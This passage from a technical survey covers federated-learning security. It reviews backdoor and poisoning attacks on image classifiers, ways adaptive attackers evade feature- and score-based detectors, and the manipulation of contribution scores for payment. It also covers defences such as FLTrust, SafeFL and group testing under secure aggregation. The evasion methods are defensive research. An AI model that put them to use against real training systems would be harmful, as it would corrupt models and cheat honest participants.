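The first two terms make the backdoor work on triggered inputs and keep the model accurate on clean ones. The other two keep the malicious update $\delta$ close to the average honest update and its hidden layers close to the honest average. Lyu and colleagues divide each distance by its maximum so that neither dominates just because of its scale.

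They report that this attack often succeeded without GeminiGuard and far less often with it, on several data sets and with uneven data, but they give the success rates only in a chart. The result suggests that hiding in both the parameters and the activations was difficult for this attacker. It is better evidence for combining tests than FedGraM's result because the attacker was trying to pass both parts of the defence.

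A stronger attacker might still do better, because the distance terms keep pulling the update towards the average even after it is well within the honest range. This weakens the backdoor without making the update any less likely to be detected. The attacker also minimises its distance from the honest average, while the server uses the maximum mean discrepancy to compare whole sets of activations between each pair of models. Lyu and colleagues chose $\lambda$, $\rho$ and $\eta$ by a greedy search but do not say what the search optimised. They did not test an adaptive untargeted attack.

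*When Does Trust Help?* (2026) studies backdoors in federated intrusion detection, where the model classifies network traffic. Its attacker imitates a simpler target, the global model it has just received. The attacker penalises any difference between how its own model and the global model represent clean data, so it does not need to estimate what honest clients will send. This approach suits backdoors well because a backdoor has to change the model's behaviour only on inputs with the trigger.

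### What an attacker could do against FedRACE

FedRACE looks for clients whose decision layers assign low probabilities to the correct classes when the server feeds them a shared set of class vectors. The paper's abstract and slides by Du and colleagues don't mention an attacker who knows this test, so the reported detection rate isn't evidence of how well FedRACE would detect one.

An attacker who could estimate the class vectors could add this statistic to its own loss. This would probably not hinder a backdoor attacker much, since it wants correct answers on ordinary inputs anyway. An untargeted attacker would have more difficulty, because its decision layer would have to classify the class vectors correctly while the whole model performed badly on real images. It might manage this by damaging only the projection layer, which produces the embeddings. FedGraM checks the embeddings but not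 the decision layer, so a server that used both tests would examine both parts of the model.

Du and colleagues use a majority vote over random subsets of clients to make detection more reliable. The vote does not make the test much harder to predict, because only the comparison group is random. A client whose statistic looks ordinary among all clients will usually look ordinary in a random subset too.

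### Poisoned prototypes

A feature test is easier to manipulate when clients report the features themselves. This happens in prototype-based federated learning, where clients share class centres instead of whole models and train towards the average centres. Zeng, Lou and colleagues (2025) found in *BAPFL* that ordinary backdoors do poorly in this system. On handwritten digits, a standard backdoor worked on over 80% of triggered images when clients shared whole models, but on only 10–20% when they shared prototypes.

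They give two reasons. Prototypes affect only how an honest client computes embeddings, so its decision layers stay unpoisoned. Some honest clients also have no examples of the attacker's target class, so their models never learn to predict it.

BAPFL works around both obstacles. Malicious clients send false class centres that push the global centre of each class away from the embeddings of triggered images. Honest clients then move their centres in the same direction, and their models become less likely to recognise a triggered image as its true class. The attacker also adjusts the trigger so that the embedding of a triggered image lies near the global centre of a target class. It prepares a separate trigger for every possible target class, which raises the chance that each honest client's model has learned at least one of the target classes.

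The attacker constructs the false centre by reflecting the centre of its triggered images across the line from the origin through the global centre. This keeps the vector's length and its angle to the global centre the same, so a server that measured only these two quantities could not tell the false centre from the centre of the triggered images.

Zeng and colleagues simulated 20 clients for 200 rounds, each with data from about five classes. The table shows the percentage of triggered images on which honest clients' models gave the attacker's answer. FEMNIST is a set of handwritten characters, and the experiment used ten of its classes.

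| Data set | Malicious clients | Ordinary scaling | Distributed backdoor | BAPFL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 10% | 13.3 | 38.5 | 87.1 |
| MNIST | 40% | 51.0 | 56.4 | 91.1 |
| FEMNIST | 10% | 13.7 | 11.7 | 87.4 |
| FEMNIST | 40% | 28.5 | 41.7 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 11.3 | 10.3 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 13.8 | 13.6 | 82.0 |

Two malicious clients out of 20 were almost as effective as eight. Both parts of the method contributed. On CIFAR-10 with two malicious clients, adding false class centres to the distributed backdoor raised its success rate from 10.3% to 45.6%, and replacing its triggers with the adjusted ones raised it to 77.4%. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 62.4% under BAPFL, compared with about 66% under the other two attacks, so the attack may be somewhat noticeable on that dataset.

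The only defence in these tests was FedPD, which combines prototypes using a robust rule based on cosine similarity and pushes different classes apart. On MNIST, BAPFL succeeded on 65.1% of triggered images with 10% malicious clients and on 79.4% with 40%. FedPD reduced the attack's success by 12 to 22 points but did not stop it. Zeng and colleagues also ran BAPFL in FedPCL, another prototype-based system with no special defence, where it succeeded on 73–82% of triggered images. They did not test it against a detector like FedGraM.

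These results do not apply directly to FedGraM or GeminiGuard, where the server computes features from the model a client sends. An attacker there must find a model that produces the desired features, whereas BAPFL's attacker can send any vector as a class centre.

### Secret or changing reference images

A defender might keep the reference images secret, or replace them every round, so that an attacker cannot compute its own score. This prevents the attacker from tuning its model to particular images, but it does not help if the attacker can change the model's behaviour on images in general.

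FedGraM's adaptive test is evidence against relying on the secrecy of the server's reference images. In the standard set-up, those images are excluded from all clients' training data and the malicious clients train only on their own images, yet they still defeated the defence under plain averaging. One way Wu and colleagues suggest obtaining reference images is to have clients contribute to a shared public set, which would give the attacker the exact images.

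*Hammer and Anvil* describes the same weakness in a detector that relies on a private data set. The attacker runs the server's procedure on its own clean data to predict whether an update will pass. GeminiGuard could be vulnerable in the same way because it works with different reference images, so the attacker's own images should be an adequate substitute for the server's.

### More layers and more tests

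Checking several layers gives the attacker more conditions to satisfy. GeminiGuard did better with three hidden layers than with one, but that comparison used an attacker who was not trying to pass the test. Lyu and colleagues did not vary the number of layers in their adaptive test, so the results do not show how much harder each extra layer makes it for an informed attacker to pass. GeminiGuard's feature test leaves out the output layer, although its parameter filter covers the whole model.

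The evidence for stacking different tests is similarly limited because it comes from a fixed attack. When each client had two classes of CIFAR-10 images, IBA succeeded on 1.6% of triggered images if GeminiGuard's first filter used only the models' weights, 3.0% if it used only cosine similarity and 5.0% if it used only distance. With all three, it stayed below 1%. These differences show that the measures catch different things, but an adaptive attacker can add a penalty for each of them. Stacking helps most when satisfying one test makes another harder to satisfy, as Wu and colleagues believe happens with FedGraM and the trimmed mean.

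*FedSurrogate* (2026) provides evidence for another kind of combination, in which the server accumulates suspicion over many rounds. It tests the defence against attackers who know all of it. In one attack, each malicious client first trains an honest model on clean data, then trains its backdoored model so that every layer's update points in nearly the same direction as the honest model's. When 20% of clients were malicious, the backdoor succeeded on 1.28% of triggered inputs, and the defence identified 99.8% of malicious clients. It also flagged 9.9% of honest clients, or about eight of the 80 honest clients in a group of 100.

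*FedSurrogate*'s explanation is that a malicious client's small remaining difference recurs round after round, while an honest client's deviations come and go. This makes hiding harder, because an update that would pass in one round may not pass as part of a long series. But the attacker imitated the direction of honest updates and did not minimise the accumulated score. An attacker who minimised that score, or who attacked in only a few rounds, could be harder to catch. An honest client with permanently unusual data would also deviate in every round.

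### Changing the defence, or measuring what the attack needs

*FedStrategist* (2025) identifies predictability as a weakness of fixed defences and proposes that the server learn which aggregation rule to use as conditions change. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) also has the server choose among existing defences, and reports that this approach stays robust even when a large share of updates is poisoned. It also introduces a new attack, Trapsetter, and warns against assuming that existing defences are secure. An attacker who did not know which rule the server had chosen would have to prepare for all of them. That may limit the damage but does not rule out an attack, because an update close enough to the honest ones can pass every rule.

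A more demanding test measures something the attacker cannot change without weakening the attack. Sun and Mustafa (2025) argue that looking for anomalies in parameters or gradients fails against attackers who imitate the statistics of honest updates. They propose testing for behaviour that a backdoor needs for its trigger to work reliably. An attacker could still add such a test to its objective, but lowering the score would make the trigger less reliable. Lowering FedGraM's score need not weaken the attack, because the score does not use the model's answers.

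## Whether contribution scores can be manipulated

A client can get a high contribution score without learning anything from its own data. Contribution scores look harder to cheat than feature tests, because a high score requires an update that improves the global model or at least agrees with it. But many scores give the most credit to updates that resemble the average of all updates, and clients receive a new global model in every round. A client with poor data can use past models to estimate the next one, and send that as its own work.

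*ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) turned this weakness into an attack. The attacker wants credit and does not want to damage the model. For example, in a group of banks that share profits by contribution, an attacking bank would take money from the others and still get a useful model. The attacker knows which scoring method the server uses, but not the method's settings, the reference data or the resulting scores. It cannot see other clients' data or updates.

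### Predicting the next global model

Let $\Delta_t=w_{t+1}-w_t$ be the change in the global model in round $t$. ACE predicts it from the previous change:

$$\hat\Delta_t=\Delta_{t-1}-H_t\,\Delta_{t-1} .$$

The matrix $H_t$ describes how the change varies as the model moves. It is too large to compute, so the attacker uses a standard algorithm, L-BFGS, to estimate the product $H_t\Delta_{t-1}$ from a few stored global models.

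Suppose the global model has one parameter, whose value was 0, then 5, then 7.5. The changes were 5 and 2.5, so the change shrank by 2.5 while the parameter rose by 5, or by 0.5 per unit. The parameter has since risen by another 2.5, so the next change should be 1.25 smaller, and the attacker sends 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25. This equals the honest update if honest training covers half the remaining distance to 10 in every round.

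In practice, predictions contain errors that can build up, so the attacker uses a prediction only if the correction $H_t\Delta_{t-1}$ is no larger in norm than the last change. Otherwise it repeats the last change with a little noise, as a simple free-rider would.

Xu and colleagues also prove a result for scores based on cosine similarity, where a client scores well if its update points in the same direction as the average. The attacker multiplies its update by $c>1$. If its weight in the average is $\alpha_m$, the average changes from $\Delta$ to

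$$\Delta'=\Delta+(c-1)\,\alpha_m\hat\Delta ,$$

which is closer in direction to the attacker's update. For any honest client, the attacker can choose a $c$ large enough to score at least as well. In practice the prediction did most of the work: on evenly spread CIFAR-10 data, raising $c$ from 1 to 2.5 increased the attacker's share of the total score only from 19.2% to 20.7%.

### What ACE gained

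Xu and colleagues tested five scoring methods in simulations on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. The federated Shapley value and leave-one-out use the loss on reference data, and CFFL uses each local model's accuracy. RFFL and GDR compare the direction of each update with the average and need no reference data. Ten clients trained for 60 rounds, and the attacker was the client that scored lowest when it behaved honestly.

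The table shows the attacker's share of the total score on CIFAR-10, in percent, without and with ACE. The number in brackets is how many places the attacker climbed in the ranking. A share can be negative because some clients' scores are negative.

| Score | Even data | Uneven amounts of data | Uneven numbers of classes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Federated Shapley value | 9.2 → 15.1 (9) | −2.4 → 13.7 (8) | −39.2 → 11.9 (5) |
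| Leave-one-out | 5.1 → 23.1 (9) | −13.6 → 17.4 (8) | – (5) |
| CFFL | 9.9 → 10.5 (9) | 8.6 → 10.6 (8) | 7.9 → 11.5 (8) |
| RFFL | 9.6 → 19.2 (9) | 4.5 → 19.6 (9) | 9.6 → 18.9 (9) |

The leave-one-out shares are missing because the published table repeats the Shapley shares in their place, probably because of a copying error. Results for GDR appear only in charts, which also show gains.

Changes in rank can exaggerate the effect of manipulation. Under CFFL with even data, the attacker rose from last place to first by gaining only 0.6 percentage points, because all ten clients had nearly equal scores. The gains under RFFL are much more serious, since a client paid in proportion to its share would receive two to four times as much.

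When data were uneven, ACE worked better than three simpler tricks: repeating the last change with noise, adding altered copies of the client's images to its data set, and doubling the update. On Tiny-ImageNet with uneven classes, ACE moved the attacker from last to second place under CFFL, while the simpler tricks left it last. With even data, adding altered copies sometimes worked slightly better than ACE.

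The attack is also faster than honest training. On CIFAR-10, a prediction took 0.004 seconds, compared with 1.10 seconds for honest training. The global model's accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points compared with honest behaviour. In one case it rose by 3.8 points, because the attacker had replaced a poor update with a prediction based on everyone's work.

### Why the countermeasures missed it

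Xu and colleagues tried six countermeasures on CIFAR-10 and gave the server the exact number of malicious updates, which was one out of ten. The table shows the range of results across the three ways of dividing the data, under CFFL and RFFL.

| Countermeasure | Client it flags | Rounds in which it caught the attacker (%) |
|---|---|---:|
| Multi-Krum | Furthest from the other updates | 1.7 |
| Trimmed mean | Most often among the extreme values | 0–1.7 |
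| FABA | Furthest from the mean | 0–1.7 |
| Sniper | Outside the largest group of similar updates | 0–3.3 |
| FoolsGold | Too similar to another client over time | 0 |
| Random guess | Any | 10 |

A rate of 1.7% is one round in 60. Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, FABA and Sniper all look for outliers. They did worse than guessing because the attacker submitted a prediction of the average, which made it look less unusual than the honest clients.

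The test of FoolsGold shows little because it included only one attacker. Several ACE clients would start from the same past models and compute the same prediction, so FoolsGold might catch them unless they added noise. None of the six countermeasures has the server make that prediction itself. The server has every global model that the attacker has, so it could run the same prediction and look for clients whose updates match it.

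### Whether a harmful update can earn a high score

The attacker's updates in ACE are useful, so ACE does not show that an attacker can damage the model and still score well. Under a score based on accuracy, the attacker deserves some of its credit, though it misrepresents where the improvement came from.

The theorem about cosine similarity covers more cases than the experiments, because its proof holds for any update, not just a good prediction. Suppose nine honest clients send 1 and an attacker sends −10. With equal weights, the mean is −0.1, so the attacker's update has a cosine similarity of 1 with the mean, while the honest updates have −1. A server can prevent this by scaling all updates to the same length before comparing them, as GDR does, and a score based on reference data would reveal the damage.

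Even a score based on reference data can miss an attacker who isn't trying to manipulate it. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) simulated five clients with evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, one of which flipped labels. They scored the clients with GTG-Shapley, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of client orderings. Under plain averaging, the attacker got 19.2% of the total score, while the honest clients got between 19.1% and 22.2%. When the server used Zeno, a rule that keeps the updates that most reduce the loss on reference data, the attacker had the highest score, 21.0%. These scores varied by about four points between runs, so the ranking means little, but no gap in the scores would have let a server identify the attacker.

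A cosine score separated the attacker, at 18.8%, from the honest clients, at 20.3% each, and varied little between runs. It was the best score at exposing an attacker who did not try to manipulate it, but it is of the type that ACE's theorem shows an attacker can inflate.

One harder test than ACE would be an attacker that plants a backdoor while also improving accuracy on clean data. If ACE's prediction raised clean accuracy by 0.5 points and the backdoor lowered it by 0.1, the client would still get a clean-data score of 0.4 points. An experiment would have to report both the client's score and the backdoor's success rate to show whether an attacker can achieve a high score and a working backdoor together.

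An attacker could also earn trust first and attack later. Che and colleagues include this attacker in their threat model and call the tactic "adaptive strategic dormancy". It is possible when the server keeps a running average of each client's scores. If the server weights the old average at 90% and the new score at 10%, a client whose average has reached 1 and who then scores 0 every round stays above 0.5 for six rounds.

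ACE could make the waiting period easier, because the attacker could build up trust without useful data. RFFL and GDR also use past scores as weights in the average, so a higher score gives a participant more influence. If the weights followed the shares in the table, an RFFL attacker with little data would have more than four times the influence it would have had honestly when it switched to harmful updates. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Pejo and colleagues tested such a switch.

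### Attacks on Shapley values

ACE's theorem is about a simple cosine score, but its experiments also covered Shapley values and leave-one-out. Pejo and colleagues, who describe ACE as an attack on the cosine score, propose a "Self Improvement" attack that targets the other two scores directly. The attacker sees the other clients' updates and the server's reference data, and uses gradient ascent to find the update with the highest score.

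Tests of the attack used five clients and a small network trained on ADULT, a data set of census records. In single rounds, the attacker's GTG-Shapley score rose by an average of 76% to 160% with even data and 54% to 68% with uneven data. When the attacker manipulated every round, its leave-one-out score rose more than twentyfold, partly because honest leave-one-out scores were close to zero.

They argue that this attacker deserves its higher score, since its updates improve the global model by the agreed measure. But the attacker has in effect trained on the test data, so the improvement may not carry over to new data. The attack also assumes far more access than ACE does, and it failed without the full reference set.

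*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes another attack, in which a client misreports its data when the server retrains a model for each group of data sets instead of reusing updates. Suppose a client owns two blocks of data. To measure the first block's leave-one-out value, the server has the clients train a model without it. The client then substitutes bad data for its second block. The resulting model is poor, so the first block appears indispensable. The attack doesn't harm the final model, which was trained before the evaluation began.

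The attack raised Shapley values by up to 210% and leave-one-out values by four orders of magnitude. Zheng and colleagues propose a different score, Truth-Shapley, under which honest reporting is a client's best strategy. The attack does not apply to the federated Shapley value, which needs no retraining.

### Duplicate clients

*On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (2024) mentions that a client can inflate its contribution by exaggerating its data or by joining as several participants. Joining as several participants works because Shapley values give a client more credit when it joins before others with the same data.

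In the earlier example without the attacker, client A or client B alone raises the score from 10% to 60%, and together they raise it to 80%, so each has a Shapley value of 35 points. Suppose B registers a second client with the same data, which leaves the model unchanged. A adds 50 points if it joins first, which happens in a third of the orders, and 20 otherwise, so its value falls to 30, while B's two clients get 40 in total. With four duplicates, A gets 25 and B's five clients get 45 in total.

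*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) found this pattern with real data. One party had images of the digits 0 and 8, and another had 2 and 8. As the second party added up to four copies of itself, its combined Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell. The gain disappeared when the experimenters replaced accuracy with a measure of value designed to resist copying.

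Another remedy is to change how the score weights the groups. The Banzhaf value, which *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) lists as resistant to copying, averages a client's effect over all groups equally. In the example, B gets 35 points alone, 35 in total with one duplicate and 11 in total with four. The same paper proposes a "Robust Shapley value", which may pay out less than the model's full value. A third option is to penalise similar data sets, but the survey *Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) notes that this breaks the balance requirement that payments add up to the full value. The penalty could also affect two honest hospitals with similar patients.

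### Letting clients score one another

When clients calculate their own scores, they can simply lie. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, propose a score called Everybody-Else that takes each client's score only from other clients' reports. Client $j$ reports a number $r_j$, which measures how much the model gains from everyone except $j$. Leaving out constants, client $i$'s share of the total is

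$$\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}r_j}{\sum_{k}\sum_{j\ne k}r_j} .$$

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues call the score resistant to direct manipulation because a client's own report does not appear in the numerator. But the report is part of the denominator, so a client can still change its own share. If three clients all report 10, each gets a third. If A reports 0 instead, the sums of the other clients' reports are 20 for A and 10 each for B and C, and A's share rises to half. If B also reports 0, A and B get half each and C gets nothing.

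Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a client can lower other clients' scores. In a six-client simulation using brain scans, each client's report accounted for 13% to 31% of another client's score. They suggest using a median instead of the sum, or looking for unusual reports. Their threat model excludes collusion and duplicate clients.

### Payment and exclusion

If scores determine payments, manipulation takes money from honest clients. Under RFFL with uneven amounts of data, ACE raised the attacker's share from 4.5% to 19.6%, which reduced the other nine clients' combined share to 80.4%. Those clients still got a good model, but the ones with the best data would have less reason to stay.

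If scores determine who may take part, a client's rank matters more than its share. When an ACE attacker moves out of last place, an honest client becomes the lowest scorer. A server that always removes the lowest scorer, as the method by Otmani and colleagues did with its penalty set to zero, would then remove that honest client.

Duplication raises a useful client's total payment, but each copy scores lower, so the server may exclude the copies. Harmful clients benefit from duplication because the harm is divided among their scores, as it was for the two attackers in the earlier example. With five such attackers, each would have a Shapley value of only about −1.1 points.

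An attacker can also target an honest client. In the "Targeted Decrease" attack by Pejo and colleagues, the attacker sends an update that lowers a chosen client's score while keeping the global model's loss almost unchanged. The attacker needs only 1% to 3% of the reference data but must see the other clients' updates. With uneven data, the target's score changed significantly in every test. On Fashion-MNIST, the target's leave-one-out score, measured in units of loss, fell by 0.26 in the second round and 0.06 in the fourth.

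The attacker's own score fell even more, so a server that removed the lowest scorer would remove the attacker first. Repeating the attack also made the global model visibly worse. An attacker with two clients might still sacrifice one of them to get a competitor excluded, though Pejo and colleagues did not test this.

Honest clients can also score poorly without any manipulation. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that scores vary by chance, because training is random and the server only approximates the scores. In another test by Pejo and colleagues, a client whose labels were all correct got 20.3% of the total GTG-Shapley score, while a client with 75% of its labels reassigned at random got 21.8%. In a payment scheme, the difference would cost the better client a little money, which later rounds might make up for. A server that excluded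 clients below 21% would remove the client with correct labels and keep the other.

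## What the server must have: reference data and sight of each update

Most of the detection methods described so far need clean reference data and access to every client's model, but a federated server may have neither. Data owners choose federated learning because they don't want to hand over their data, and many also want to hide their updates.

### FLTrust

FLTrust, a defence from 2021, uses reference data for training instead of testing. In every round, the server trains its own copy of the global model on a small clean data set, which gives it an update of its own, $\Delta_0$. Client $k$'s trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's, with negative values set to zero:

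$$s_k=\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{\langle\Delta_k,\Delta_0\rangle}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}\Big).$$

The server then scales every client's update to the length of its own and averages the results, using the trust scores as weights.

Suppose the server's update is (3, 4), which has length 5. Clients A and B are honest, while M and Q are malicious.

| Client | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Scaled update |
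|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) |
| B | (0, 10) | 0.80 | 0.80 | (0, 5) |
| M | (−30, −40) | −1 | 0 | (−3, −4) |
| Q | (240, −70) | 0.35 | 0.35 | (4.8, −1.4) |

The plain mean of the four updates is (53.5, −24.25), but FLTrust's weighted average is (2.62, 3.02), close to the server's own update. M has no influence. Q still gets a sixth of the total weight because its update points partly in the same direction as the server's. An honest client whose update is at a right angle to the server's would get no weight. This could happen to the hospital with the rare disease if the server had no images of that disease.

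In 2026, Perifanis and Pavlidis tested FLTrust on their sketch classifier, where ten clients train only the decision layer of a model the provider has already trained centrally. The provider can keep some of its training images, so the researchers gave the server 1,000 of them, 100 per class. The table compares FLTrust with plain averaging, in percentages, when malicious clients plant a backdoor.

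| Malicious clients | Their weight, plain averaging | Their weight, FLTrust | Backdoor success, plain averaging | Backdoor success, FLTrust |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 34.3 | 18.2 | 21.9 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 50.1 | 26.6 | 31.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 54.7 | 50.2 |

When three clients flipped labels, FLTrust also reduced the attack's success rate from 12.6% to 0.8%. It did not measurably reduce ordinary accuracy, and it lengthened training by only 6.4%.

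With three attackers, FLTrust roughly halved their weight but cut the backdoor's success by 92%. Perifanis and Pavlidis think that scaling all updates to the same length explains part of the difference. FLTrust gave every client a positive score in every round, so it did not strictly detect anyone. Scores averaged 0.38 to 0.43 for honest clients and 0.16 to 0.29 for malicious ones. With five attackers, the backdoor was still growing slowly, from 3.0% at round 40 to 4.0% at round 50, so longer training might have made it stronger. When all ten clients were malicious, their updates still agreed broadly with the server's, because 80% of each client's data was clean.

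These are single runs under favourable conditions, with reference images from the same collection of sketches as the clients' data. Even so, honest clients scored far below 1. One reason may be that the clients held the sketches that were hardest for the initial model, while the server's images were a random sample.

### Incomplete or mismatched reference data

FedGraM needs only one image per class, but no class can be missing. Wu and colleagues suggest that a data owner could act as the server and collect the images, instead of using the shared public set mentioned earlier. They acknowledge that either method may miss some classes. When they left classes out, FedGraM no longer withstood the Min-Sum attack, which pushes against honest updates while staying within their usual distances from one another. With images from only five of ten classes, the server can measure only 10 of the 45 angles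 between classes, so a model that confuses the other five classes can still score well.

Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, deliberately used poor reference data. For a task with handwritten letters and digits, they gave the server 900 computer-generated characters in a cursive font. Where clients wrote a letter in both upper and lower case, the server had only one of the two. For CIFAR-10, they used 900 photographs from another collection, STL-10, which lacks CIFAR-10's frog class.

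Their server can filter updates by angle, much as FLTrust does, or by an estimate of how much each update would improve the loss on the server's data. If $g_0$ is the gradient of that loss, the estimate for client $i$ is

$$-\langle\Delta_i,g_0\rangle-\rho\,\lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2 .$$

The second term penalises long updates. With $g_0=(-1,0)$ and $\rho=0.1$, an update of (2, 1) scores 1.5, while an update in the same direction but ten times as long scores −30. The server removes the lowest-scoring updates, which make up a fixed share of the total, then combines the rest with the geometric median and limits the length of the result. It then trains the new global model briefly on its own data.

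This last step makes the server an extra honest participant, so training can progress even when most clients in a round are malicious. Mai and colleagues report large gains in accuracy, in some cases with more than half of the clients malicious. Their attackers used an equal mix of reversed updates and shifted labels, and did not try to pass the filter. The results suggest that imperfect data can help against simple attacks, but they don't contradict FedGraM's failure under Min-Sum.

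### SafeFL: reference data built from past models

Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, propose a server that makes its own reference data. Their method, SafeFL, records the global model during the first 25 or 30 rounds. It then searches for 100 artificial examples that would make a model learn in the same way. Starting from a recorded model $w_t$, the server trains on these examples for 15 steps to obtain $\hat w$, and adjusts the examples to reduce

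$$\lVert\hat w-w_{t+15}\rVert^2 .$$

It repeats this thousands of times from different starting rounds. In the one-parameter example used to explain ACE, the global model moved from 0 to 5 to 7.5, and a single artificial data point at 10 would reproduce both steps. The artificial examples don't have to resemble anyone's real data, as long as malicious models have a higher loss on them than honest ones.

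SafeFL has two variants:

- SafeFL-ML treats a client as honest if its model's loss is no higher than the median, and gives more weight to models with lower losses.
- SafeFL-CL groups the losses with a clustering algorithm and keeps the largest group, so the number of rejected clients can vary.

Both reject a model only for the current round, because an attacker may behave honestly in some rounds.

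Dou and colleagues simulated 100 clients on CIFAR-10, 30 of them malicious, with moderately uneven data. They compared SafeFL with FLAME, FLDetector, FLTrust and four other detectors. DeepSight inspects the models' layers, BackdoorIndicator uses data unlike the training data, FreqFed analyses the frequencies in the weights, and FedREDefense checks how well it can reconstruct each update. The table shows the percentage of clients that each method classified correctly, averaged over all rounds.

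| Method | No attack | Fang, for the trimmed mean | Scaled backdoor | Distributed backdoor | "Adaptive" attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FLAME | 57 | 78 | 84 | 82 | 77 |
| FLDetector | 65 | 96 | 100 | 89 | 85 |
| FLTrust | 82 | 85 | 75 | 80 | 70 |
| DeepSight | 100 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 77 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 95 | 73 | 94 | 100 | 71 |
| FreqFed | 81 | 89 | 84 | 89 | 82 |
| FedREDefense | 78 | 85 | 87 | 75 | 85 |
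| SafeFL-ML | 94 | 90 | 91 | 94 | 89 |
| SafeFL-CL | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |

The figures for SafeFL-ML cannot come from the rule as published. The rule keeps the half of the clients with the lowest losses, so with 100 honest clients and no attackers it would reject 50 of them, and its accuracy would be 50%, not the reported 94%. With 30 attackers among the 100 clients, accuracy could be at most 80%. The published false positive and false negative rates also seem to be swapped, since they match the reported accuracy only when reversed. If so, SafeFL-CL rejected 6% of honest clients and missed 3% of malicious ones under the adaptive attack. SafeFL-CL's rule is consistent with its results, but these errors are a reason to wait for an independent test.

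Under the adaptive attack, SafeFL-CL classified 94% to 97% of clients correctly on all five image data sets. Dou and colleagues take this attack from earlier work, so it probably does not target SafeFL's artificial data. An attack that does looks feasible, because the artificial data depend only on global models that the clients also receive. An attacker could build a similar set and train its model to have a low loss on that set.

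SafeFL also depends on the early rounds, when the server clusters the local models by their parameters and averages only the largest cluster. This step assumes that most clients are honest and that their models resemble one another. When Dou and colleagues used a different clustering algorithm for it, SafeFL-CL's accuracy under the distributed backdoor fell from 100% to 72%. An attack such as *A Little Is Enough*, which keeps every parameter within the range found in honest models, might therefore corrupt the artificial data before detection begins.

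### How secure aggregation hides updates

FLTrust and SafeFL both require the server to examine each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents. In a common version, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose A, B and M have updates of 1, 2 and −9. A and B share the number 40, A and M share −25, and B and M share 13. They send

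$$1+40-25=16,\qquad 2-40+13=-25,\qquad -9+25-13=3 .$$

The server adds the three messages and gets −6, which is also the sum of the true updates, but M's message looks no more suspicious than the others.

The server can still test the new global model and find that something has gone wrong, but it can't tell which participant caused the damage. It also can't apply the usual forms of Krum, the median or norm clipping, which need the separate updates.

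Hiding individual updates from the server gives clients some privacy, as the sketch experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis shows. The server identified all the classes behind a single client's update, but from the combined update of five or ten clients it recovered only 75% of the class counts. It would have recovered 80% by assuming equal numbers of every class. These results are for updates to the decision layer after one training step, and updates to a whole network can reveal much more.

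### Finding one attacker from group results

FedGT borrows an idea from medical testing, where a laboratory can mix samples from several people and test each mixture. The server puts the clients into overlapping groups and uses secure aggregation within each group. It then tests each group's combined model on reference data and works out which clients could have caused the results.

Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025), in *Detect & Score*, illustrate the method with five clients and three groups.

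| Client | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 1 | in | – | in |
| 2 | – | in | – |
| 3 | in | – | – |
| 4 | in | in | in |
| 5 | – | in | in |

If client 5 is the only attacker, groups 2 and 3 produce bad models and group 1 produces a good one. No other client belongs to exactly groups 2 and 3, so the server can identify client 5 without seeing its update. Each client belongs to a different set of groups, so this works whichever of the five is malicious.

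Identifying malicious clients becomes harder when there are more attackers or the tests are unreliable. If clients 1 and 2 are both malicious, all three groups fail, as they would if client 4 were the only attacker. If client 5 attacks but group 3's model happens to pass, the results wrongly implicate client 2. FedGT therefore calculates how likely each client is to be malicious instead of looking up an exact pattern of results.

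The group sums in this example do not by themselves reveal any single update, but the server can learn one if it excludes client 5 and then asks the other four clients for the sum of the same updates. Subtracting group 1's sum, which covers clients 1, 3 and 4, leaves client 2's update. A real system would have to account for this when choosing its groups.

### Quality Inference and the combined method

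Quality Inference leaves secure aggregation unchanged and compares the global model from one round to the next. It works when the server picks different clients at random each round. Each round normally improves the model less than the one before, so a larger improvement suggests that that round's clients were better than the previous round's. The better clients gain a point, and the previous round's clients lose one. If a round brings no improvement, its clients lose a point.

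For example, if accuracy rises by two points in round 1, rises by three in round 2 and falls by one in round 3, each client from round 2 adds one to its score, while those from rounds 1 and 3 each lose one. An honest client will sometimes lose score because of the other clients in its round. Over many rounds these losses should even out, while an attacker's score keeps falling. Xhemrishi and colleagues consider the original method too inaccurate for detection, and it cannot work when every client takes part in every round.

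They combine the two methods by applying Quality Inference's comparisons to FedGT's groups. In a simplified version, each pair of groups is compared once, and clients in the better group gain a point while those in the worse group lose one. Suppose the models from groups 1, 2 and 3 reach 70%, 55% and 52% accuracy. Group 1 wins both its comparisons, group 2 wins one and loses one, and group 3 loses both. Client 5, the attacker, gets the lowest score, −2, while client 3 gets 2 and the others get 0. If group 3 had beaten group 2, client 2 would have tied with the attacker at −2. Using different groups in later rounds helps to break such ties, and the full method also compares groups from neighbouring rounds.

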